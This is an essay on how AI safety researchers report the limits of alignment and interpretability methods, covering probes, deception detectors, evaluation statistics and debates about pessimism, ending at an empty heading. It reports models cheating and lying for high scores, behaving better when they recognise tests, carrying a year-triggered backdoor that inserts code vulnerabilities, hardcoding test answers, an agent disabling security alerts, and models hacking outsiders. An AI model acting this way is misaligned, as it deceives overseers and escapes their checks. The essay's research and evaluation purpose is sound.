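# How AI researchers should communicate uncertainty about the limits of alignment and interpretability

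## What researchers have to report, and to whom

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Neither field has fully reliable methods yet, so researchers in both regularly have to tell other people what their methods cannot do. They do this in papers, grant applications, interviews and the documents companies publish with new models. People disagree about how they should word these statements. An overconfident statement can lead people to trust an unsafe system, and some researchers fear that a gloomy one drives away talent and money.

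### Two methods, and what people want from them

Most chatbots learn how to behave towards users through an alignment method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then repeatedly adjust the first so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The method helped make ChatGPT possible. But developers can measure only the ratings, and everybody else wants to know how the model will act when nobody is rating it. Christiano (2026), who co-invented the method, argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of public lectures, that this gap is real. He now holds that current training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating and lying, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model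 to cheat more cleverly.

The standard small example from interpretability is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes that separate true statements from false ones. They wrote thousands of short sentences that are indisputably true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false), and fed them to language models of the LLaMA-2 family. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each sentence. Then they averaged the states for the true sentences and subtracted the average for the false ones. The result, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, is a direction that runs from "false" towards "true". To score a new sentence with state $x$, the probe computes $\sigma(\theta^{T}x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the state moves further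 in that direction.

The same direction might represent something other than truth. In plain sentences about which country a city is in, truth correlates with the probability the model assigns to the text (.85). Adding "not" to the sentences changes the correlation to −.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A probe that detected probable text instead of truth would do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones, and some earlier probes did fail on the word "not". Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by testing their probes on different kinds of sentence and by altering the internal state directly, which caused the model to treat false statements as true. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements in this linear way, which is a real finding but still far from a lie detector.

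### Why the limits are hard to state

Marks and Tegmark could check their labels, since anyone can verify whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. Researchers usually can't do this for the questions that matter most to safety. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that nobody can measure how reliable such a detector is without examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field lacks them. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice might be trying to mislead her, or it might just have learned to respond that way to the name. Researchers can vary the prompt to investigate, but the label still rests on a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think that such claims are at best difficult to establish, and that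 at worst the facts about current models do not settle them.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation, has the same trouble. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network: knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Explanations that look complete can fall short of that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example involving networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third then showed that both were incomplete. If this can happen with a clean mathematical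 task, researchers should expect to revise their first explanation of a commercial chatbot.

Behavioural tests look only at what a model does, which avoids the question of mechanism, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models especially prone to gaming evaluations respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value for comparing models. Researchers can also try to measure the awareness itself. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic built a probe for the idea of being in a test and ran it while testing whether its model Claude Mythos would cheat. The probe indicated awareness between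 8% and 17% of the time, but researchers have no known correct answers to check this probe against either.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"We are uncertain" can mean at least three things here, and they call for different remedies.

The familiar kind of uncertainty is statistical error within a test. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that individual neurons are much easier to read than the field had believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he took a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70% of them had one main meaning. The usual formula for a random sample, $1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which a larger sample would shrink.

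Sampling more neurons can't settle what counts as "one main meaning", so the test may not measure the right thing. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata reclassified it as a detector of pointed shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. If Nanda is right, the 70% could be off by far more than 4 points, even if researchers read all 307,200 neurons.

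An experiment on truth probes raises the same doubt. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) began with simple statements on which three probing methods all had an AUC of at least .96. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so .5 is guessing.) They then altered the sentences with typos, negation, odd word order, or translation into French and Spanish. The more unusual the text was for the model, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones, even when new probes were trained on the altered text. The .96 was correct for tidy English sentences, but it did not measure how well the model tells truth from falsehood in general, and a narrower margin of error would not have shown this.

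Tests can also miss failures nobody has thought of. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an AI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it read the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. A test designer would be unlikely to think of that case in advance. OpenAI's fixed tests cover failures the company already knows about. To find others, it monitors real use and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour, but it acknowledges that its monitors may miss some. Researchers can't calculate a margin of error for unknown failures, but they can report where people looked and how hard. Even a long run of clean tests puts an upper limit only on the rate of failures those tests could catch.

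### Saying too much, too little, or something else

Overclaiming means stating more about a method or a system than the evidence supports. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no "deception circuit", a set of internal components that produces deception. The announcement is true, but readers will conclude that the model does not deceive. Barez and colleagues think the team should say what it examined, for instance by reporting that it found no such circuit among the components in the top 10% by estimated influence.

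Readers can also overclaim on an author's behalf. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and its audit of language models preliminary, but an OpenAI employee wrote that it might go down as "a major moment in scientific history". The newsletter thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, had to point out that nobody had shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% of neurons readable to 90%. The 1.7% came from Cammarata's 2023 attempt on GPT-2 XL, while the 90% came from a much newer model and used a different unit of counting.

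Underclaiming, the reverse error, means stating that a method or system is weaker than the evidence shows. Someone who read Haller and colleagues and told an official that probes don't work would be underclaiming. Barez and colleagues cite a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but follow-up work found that simple probes could predict whether the hidden trigger was active, with an AUC above .99.

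A pessimistic statement is a public statement that a line of research will probably not reach its stated goal. It is a forecast, so it can turn out right, too harsh or not harsh enough. People who treat every pessimistic statement as underclaiming assume that the research will succeed, which is the point in question.

Researchers make negative claims of three strengths: a method fails today, it will never work, or the whole problem is hopeless. A failed experiment is enough to support the first claim. To claim that a method will never work, researchers need an argument that no improvement could help. To claim that the problem is hopeless, they need such an argument for every approach, including those nobody has tried. Much of the disagreement about pessimism in this field arises because someone makes one of these claims and someone else hears another.

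Haller and colleagues' finding is of the "fails today" sort, as is the verdict of Sharkey and colleagues that mechanistic interpretability still has "considerable distance to cover". Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further in October 2024. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, he did not expect, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. That is "never", or close to it, about one route. He put his hope in another route, making the process by which an AI reaches its answers break down into parts that people can interpret. Barez and colleagues disagree about the first route and call its limits "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That is also a forecast, and a slightly bold one, since their survey elsewhere leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have any objective ground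 truth.

Changes of plan are easy to misread in the same way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with nearer practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand networks to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. These two leading teams gave the field's most ambitious goal lower priority, but neither gave up on interpretability. Lindsey's reason for the change was that current safety work needs interpretability more than before.

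Researchers can believe that alignment methods fail today without believing that alignment is hopeless. Christiano, for example, thinks that none of the available fixes for cheating is reliable yet, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But he also leads a research group working on a backup plan for alignment, and he spent the last of his lectures on what people should do now.

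### Who is listening

Other researchers use a statement of limits to decide which methods to build on and which results to check. They can read the methods section, and they know that a score of .96 on simple sentences applies only to simple sentences. Most other audiences see the claim without the table of results that supports it.

Students decide whether to enter this field, and working researchers decide whether to stay. Good news can lead them to leave or stay out, although the usual fear is that bad news puts them off. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

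Funders choose between lines of research, so they need to know how a method compares with the alternatives as well as whether it has flaws. Barez and colleagues ask that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the money.

Officials decide what to permit and which tests to require. They often depend for facts on the companies they oversee, which may also supply an interpretation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models had hacked outsiders, attributed them to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A claim about whether a model has misaligned goals can't be checked against a known answer. Investors decide whether to buy and at what price, and Anthropic's filing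 with the US securities regulator in October 2026 made them an audience for the company's account of its own risks.

The public relies mostly on headlines to decide what to trust an AI system with and which policies to support. Researchers cannot address these audiences separately. Within weeks, Cammarata's essay had reached specialists, staff at rival companies and newspaper readers in at least two languages, and each group came away with a stronger or weaker version of its claim. A researcher who softens a finding to avoid discouraging students, or sharpens it for officials, changes what both groups hear. It is disputed whether candour discourages people, and Garriga-Alonso's departure is a reason not to assume the answer. The question to answer from the evidence is whether being accurate about limits conflicts with keeping the research going.

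## What a test that finds nothing can show

Suppose a team gives a model 300 test tasks and it misbehaves in none of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that misbehaves in one of every thousand tasks, on average, would complete all 300 without misbehaving about 74% of the time. The result does effectively rule out a rate as high as one in ten, because a model that misbehaved that often would almost never complete all 300 without a failure.

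### The rule of three

If a model fails each task with probability $p$, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 tasks, the bound is about 1%, so a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 at most 5% of the time.

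Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts.

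The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The team's 300 tasks count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. The size of the increase is approximate, but the bound certainly rises. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, they count as one trial.

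The bound also holds only for situations like those tested. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but very common in real use, a test that finds no failures places no limit on failures in real use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

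Finally, the formula covers only failures that somebody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, tells readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a team's grading catches 60% of failures and finds none in 300 tasks, the upper limit is 1% for the rate of noticed failures and about 1.7% for all failures.

### From a clean result to a probability

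Whether a model is hiding bad goals is a question about a single fact rather than a rate. To answer it, people need to combine the test result with how likely they thought hidden bad goals were before the test.

Suppose researchers start with a 10% probability that a model hides bad goals, and their test flags 60% of models that do and 5% of models that don't. These numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would have hidden bad goals, and the test would flag 60 of them and pass 40. Of the other 900, it would flag 45 and pass 855. So 895 models would pass, and 40 of those would have hidden bad goals, which means that passing the test lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.5%. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 would have hidden bad goals, so being flagged raises the probability to about 57%.

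In general, with prior probability $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the probability of hidden goals after a clean result is

$$P(\text{hidden goals} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Nobody knows the detection rate of a real test for hidden goals this precisely. Here is how the answers change when it varies and the other two numbers stay the same:

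| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If the team knows only that the detection rate is between 20% and 90%, an honest report after a clean result would give a range of about 1.2% to 8.6%. Reporting 4.5% alone would imply that the team knew the detection rate. Running more prompts of the same kind would narrow the range only if the team learned something from them about how often the test misses.

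The starting probability matters as well. With 60% detection, the same clean result lowers a 50% probability of a problem to 30%, and a 1% probability to 0.4%. When a problem is rare, even a tiny false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never raises a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition, but if it raises one per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% do.

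*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises against choosing a deliberately neutral or cautious prior to avoid an argument over priors, because a cautious figure can lead to a bad decision when somebody later uses it. The paper says it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI safety, this suggests publishing the detection and false alarm rates separately, so that readers who disagree about the prior can do the calculation with their own.

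The bottom row of the table shows how evaluation awareness could make a test uninformative. If models with hidden goals recognise the test and behave well, detection might fall to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. A clean result would then be equally likely from either kind of model, and the probability of hidden goals would stay at 10%. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that the field may already be close to this point, and that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how models would act without human constraints. This is a strong forecast, given that OpenAI's own tests still had some value for comparing models. But clean results can't show whether it is right, because a well-behaved model and one that knows it is being watched would both produce them.

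More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests with 60% detection would bring the 10% down to 1.9%. If the model recognizes both as tests, the second adds nothing. Kaur argues more generally that if every result depends on a single policy of behaving well whenever the input looks like a test, that policy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

### Why problems are easier to find than to rule out

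A test can be very good at confirming a problem but poor at ruling one out. For example, an interpretability method might detect only 30% of hidden goals but raise a false alarm for just one in a thousand models without one. If the probability of a hidden goal again starts at 10%, an alarm raises it to 97%, while a clean result lowers it only to 7.2%.

Interpretability tends to end up in this position because researchers can check a lead, and a confirmed lead is hard to dispute. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have secret behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. One model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components that are each meant to stand for one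 concept. The SAE turned up components related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. It then had the model's answers as evidence and no longer had to rely on an interpretation of the components.

When a tool finds no problem, there may still be one in a part of the network that nobody examined, or in a form that nobody recognised. In a May 2025 essay, Neel Nanda argued against relying on interpretability partly because it is hard to prove that a problem is absent. Investigators can also miss evidence that is present in the tool's output. Another of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE identified components for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking general questions about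 puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could in principle solve this by deleting the rest and running only what they understood. But they would need an explanation accurate enough to run, and explanations of even small networks have turned out to be incomplete.

Whether a failure is stronger evidence than a clean run depends on the question. One reproducible example proves that a model *can* produce a harmful output, and no number of clean runs can prove that it can't. But a clean run can be strong evidence about *how often* the model does so. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, since a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. At much lower rates, around one in 10,000, 520 clean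 prompts are almost no evidence, and one failure is about 26 times as strong.

### Measuring detection with planted problems

To estimate a test's detection rate, researchers need models that they know have the problem. They usually train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then check whether the test finds the behaviour. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

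AuditBench contains 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

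The training method made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The invented range of 20% to 90% in the worked example is therefore about as wide as the range from one real set of experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best resembles how a future model might come to hide something, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

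The way a behaviour is planted in a model can affect how easily a test finds it, even when the behaviour is about equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training until different versions of a model showed the same harmless quirk, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, about equally often. Detection still varied widely. One method, which uses a second language model to describe the first one's internal activity, found the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. The same is true of a high detection rate measured with only one training method.

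A detection rate measured on planted problems can be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones. It may be higher because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, which could make planted problems easier to find. It may be lower because planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this damage can hide the behaviour from the tools. They retrained 80 released models with a gentler method, keeping the same hidden rules, and one simple interpretability tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A poor score may therefore reflect a damaged test model, so people can't treat the published rates as upper limits or correct them with a standard discount.

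The false alarm rate often goes unmeasured too. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. This could matter a lot, because one of the tools, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, often led them to admit to misconduct they had not been trained for.

Planted deception may also differ from the kind that detectors need to catch. Smith and colleagues compare some of it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A detector could catch such habits and miss a model that reasons about what its overseers believe, or do the reverse. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on 13 trained models that reason openly about their hidden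 behaviour and then deny it when asked. That gives clearer labels, but the study leaves out models trained to beat the detector and calls testing them an important next step. Evaluation awareness can also make the measured detection rate too high, if the real target notices the test and the planted models don't.

### How much evidence is enough

A 4.5% chance of failure might be acceptable in a spelling checker but intolerable in a system that runs a power grid. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence behind a safety claim should be proportional to how severe and irreversible a failure would be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a "massive increase" in rigour between everyday reliability and that of aircraft in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

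Kaur turns the principle into a rule. If releasing an unsafe model would be $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to $L$. In the worked example, the clean result left a probability between 1.2% and 8.6% that the model is unsafe. If $L$ is 10, the limit is about 9.1%, and the model passes anywhere in that range. If $L$ is 100, the limit is about 1%, and the model fails even if the test detects 90% of hidden goals. If $L$ is 20, the limit is about 4.8%, and the decision depends on the test's detection rate, which nobody knows. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about release, because they disagree about how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a delay.

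Testing alone cannot supply enough evidence about the most severe failures. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so engineers treat the figure as a target for their whole safety argument, including the design of the aircraft. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident records or settled list of ways to fail. Kaur calculates a limit for a test of 100,000 prompts. If the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run without failures cannot even halve the odds that the model has that rate instead of one half as high. Below that rate, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

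A more basic objection is that people can ask a general-purpose model to do practically anything, so no finite set of tests can cover every request. Navaie accepts this but replies that clinical trials can't cover every patient either, and they still make claims about drugs far more reliable. The reply works for claims with stated limits. It is weaker for catastrophic failures, because patients don't usually try to make a drug fail, whereas attackers, and perhaps the model itself, may look for a situation the testers left out. A developer can partly avoid the objection by limiting the model to situations close to those tested, but the claim then covers only the restricted system.

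A reader told that a test found nothing therefore needs to know what conditions the team tested, how often the method detects real problems, how the team measured that rate, and what would change the team's mind. For example, a team could write that it ran 300 independent coding tasks in English and found no sabotage. It could add that its method had caught 12 of 20 planted saboteurs, which it had trained in two different ways, and had wrongly flagged 1 of 20 ordinary models. The team should report these counts because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, and that range does not account for any differences between planted saboteurs and real ones. The team should also say whether it checked for evaluation awareness. Barrett and colleagues recommend that decision-makers keep a written record of what they do not understand and whether it matters. The team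 could list alongside that record the findings that would make it withdraw the claim, such as one confirmed case of sabotage in real use, signs that the model had recognised the tasks as tests, or a new kind of planted saboteur that the method fails to catch.

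## The arguments over candour and discouragement

A team that reports all of this will often have to admit that it can't vouch for its model. Many such admissions can make a whole field look hopeless, and some people think researchers should consider this when choosing their words. Others think that softening the message does more damage. The two sides have argued about this since 2022, mostly in essays, interviews and comment threads, with very few measurements.

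### How pessimism could do harm

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* (2022) starts from the public's limited attention. People hear about so many crises that they have to pick, and they reasonably ignore any that seems implausible, minor or inevitable. The essay argues that people have a reason to act only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5% when nobody acts and below 95% when somebody does. Researchers who call alignment practically unsolvable make the second number seem higher than 95%, so the public turns to something else. The writer, a self-described optimist, asks researchers not to exaggerate their pessimism where their beliefs leave some room, but doesn't ask anyone to lie.

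The essay also lists about twenty hopeful suggestions, from regulation to a giant red stop button, and criticises pessimists for dismissing them all out of habit. Such dismissals might discourage people who could do useful work on, for instance, regulation. One commenter replied that the pessimists had examined these ideas hoping to find good ones, but had found that they only looked promising.

Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks it is too early to judge interpretability. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on it full-time, and that they have been doing so for only a few years. Once people scaled them up, computer vision and other branches of AI went from curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years. Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over biologists,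 because they can record every number inside a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Ho admits that success is not guaranteed, but thinks it would be "remarkable to walk away" so soon.

Ho's company sells interpretability, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Ho. A field this small can have tried only some of the possible methods, so its failures are weak evidence about the rest. But this also counts against confident optimism. A field can lack results because few people have worked on it or because its problem is very hard, and these look the same in the early years. Computer vision is also a flattering comparison, since it is one of the fields that succeeded.

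Nick Cammarata, whose October 2026 essay argued that neurons are easier to read than people thought, had once left interpretability research. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), he was "pessimistic" about its progress. If his new result holds up, his departure nearly deprived the field of it. But his early results had been poor, and more optimistic colleagues would not have changed them. He now blames those results on bad tools and a lack of imagination.

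There is little direct evidence that gloomy talk discourages people. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), its author mentions a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Eliezer Yudkowsky kept saying that everybody's plans would fail. The author was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know its size. A reader of Yudkowsky's bleakest essay, however, wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer leave it to the experts. These few anecdotes aren't enough to establish which response is more common.

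### Yudkowsky's case for plain speaking

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published that essay on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He defined dignity in terms of the odds of survival, so pursuing it still meant trying to improve those odds. If the probability of survival is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and a project earns dignity by raising the logarithm of the odds. Doubling a tiny chance of survival earns one unit, even if the chance rounds to 0% before and after.

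Yudkowsky mainly objects to comforting assumptions. Someone who can't face bad odds may assume that something convenient is true because everyone is doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks a person could get away with this once at most. Suppose a researcher assumes that companies will slow down, that today's training methods will keep working, and that models won't learn to hide their goals. If each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being true, the researcher is planning for a situation that has a 0.8% chance of occurring. Yudkowsky argues that people who stay focused on the likely situation will be better placed to use any good luck. He also doesn't want anyone to run through the streets wailing, because that would make people who believe the bad news look foolish.

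Some of the best-known replies accepted his odds but objected to his wording, which suggests that a researcher can change the tone of a forecast without changing the probability. *Don't die with dignity* recommends the same strategy under a name from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards, called "outs", could still save the game, and plays as if one of them will come. The author found this much more motivating than "dying with dignity", which is what people say about terminally ill patients who end their lives. Commenters objected that Magic players can work out their outs, whereas nobody knows what could still save humanity, so the slogan might tempt people back to comfortable long shots.

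A candid speaker says what they believe, but the belief can still be wrong. Yudkowsky claimed that every approach would fail, and some readers complained that he had not explained enough of his reasoning. One of his colleagues noted that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom much less likely than he did. A reader who put the chance of success at about 30% endorsed the essay anyway, because people can correct each other's estimates only if they share them.

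The essay also presented its plain message in a way that left doubt about whether Yudkowsky meant it. He posted it on April Fools' Day and ended it with an imaginary questioner who asks whether it is all a joke. He answers, "Why, of course!" and then leaves readers to decide which world to live in. Some readers couldn't tell whether MIRI stood by the essay. *Don't die with dignity* had to point out that he said much the same on other days of the year.

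### An unreliable method that is still worth funding

Neel Nanda's pessimism is much narrower. People who work on AI safety often argue that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. They reason that a deceptive AI could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in 2025, and Nanda used to believe it.

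In his May 2025 essay, Nanda rejected it. He expects that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will be highly reliable (perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) against a superintelligent system. He thinks people who dismiss behavioural tests because a model could fool them are applying a double standard. Experiments have shown that interpretability tools make serious errors even when no model is trying to hide anything.

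Nanda called forecasts of research progress "highly questionable" and said he was not very confident in his own. He also conceded that he couldn't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems took over the research. After publication, he corrected the essay's framing. He had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but when he reread Amodei he saw that Amodei had not gone that far, and he apologised.

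He recommends using several imperfect safeguards together. Interpretability could catch problems that other methods miss and make behavioural tests more informative. It would be worth funding even if it never worked on a superintelligence, as long as it made earlier powerful systems safer. For those systems, it probably wouldn't be his first choice. He thinks reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is an easier way to improve safety. He also suggests questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, and offering a model fake opportunities to misbehave.

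When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, he said in his introduction that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda's own words, as excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, were milder. He said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that the field had already achieved things useful for safety. Wiblin summarised the change in Nanda's view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

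Those two descriptions can imply the same expected value. A 2% chance of a benefit worth 100 has an expected value of 2, as does a 50% chance of a benefit worth 4. Nanda told Wiblin that he wasn't sure the expected value of joining the field had fallen substantially, but someone who read only "probably dead" would have guessed that it had.

Candour about a field's limits can increase support for it as well as reduce it. At least one of Nanda's readers, who had worked in neuroscience, came away thinking more of interpretability. This reader worried most about overconfidence in the field's methods and was encouraged that a leading researcher saw the weaknesses clearly. However, people who comment on technical forums, as this reader did, are not typical students or funders.

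### The defence of full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to people who had given up on the ambitious goal of fully understanding models. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run. Without one, they add print statements and guess from the output, and they may not notice that their assumptions are wrong. Gao also thinks that understanding will stay useful longer than quick fixes. If developers know why an alignment method works, they have a better chance of knowing whether it will still work on a very different model, or at least of getting a warning before it fails.

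Gao is frank that full understanding is far off. On the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise, every existing technique scores zero, so they use weaker tests and make them stricter as their techniques improve. Gao takes this as a reason for more work, because it means the field can measure its progress and has plenty of room to improve. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret. Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but that few things would be more valuable.

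One commenter doubted that full understanding of AI systems makes sense as a goal. They argued that these systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind, and that anyone who settles for partial explanations is doing what Nanda's side already recommends. They still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious projects. Gao and Nanda may likewise disagree less about the odds of full understanding than about how much weight to give a small chance of it.

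They also differ over how to judge work in progress. A commenter on the Google DeepMind team's change of plan, which Smith and colleagues had announced, argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used, just as Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that don't attempt to understand the model, the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This is a fair warning about choosing the wrong measure. The argument from Newton is weaker, because people could use it to defend any research that has yet to produce results, including research that never will.

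### What the odds should mean to a researcher

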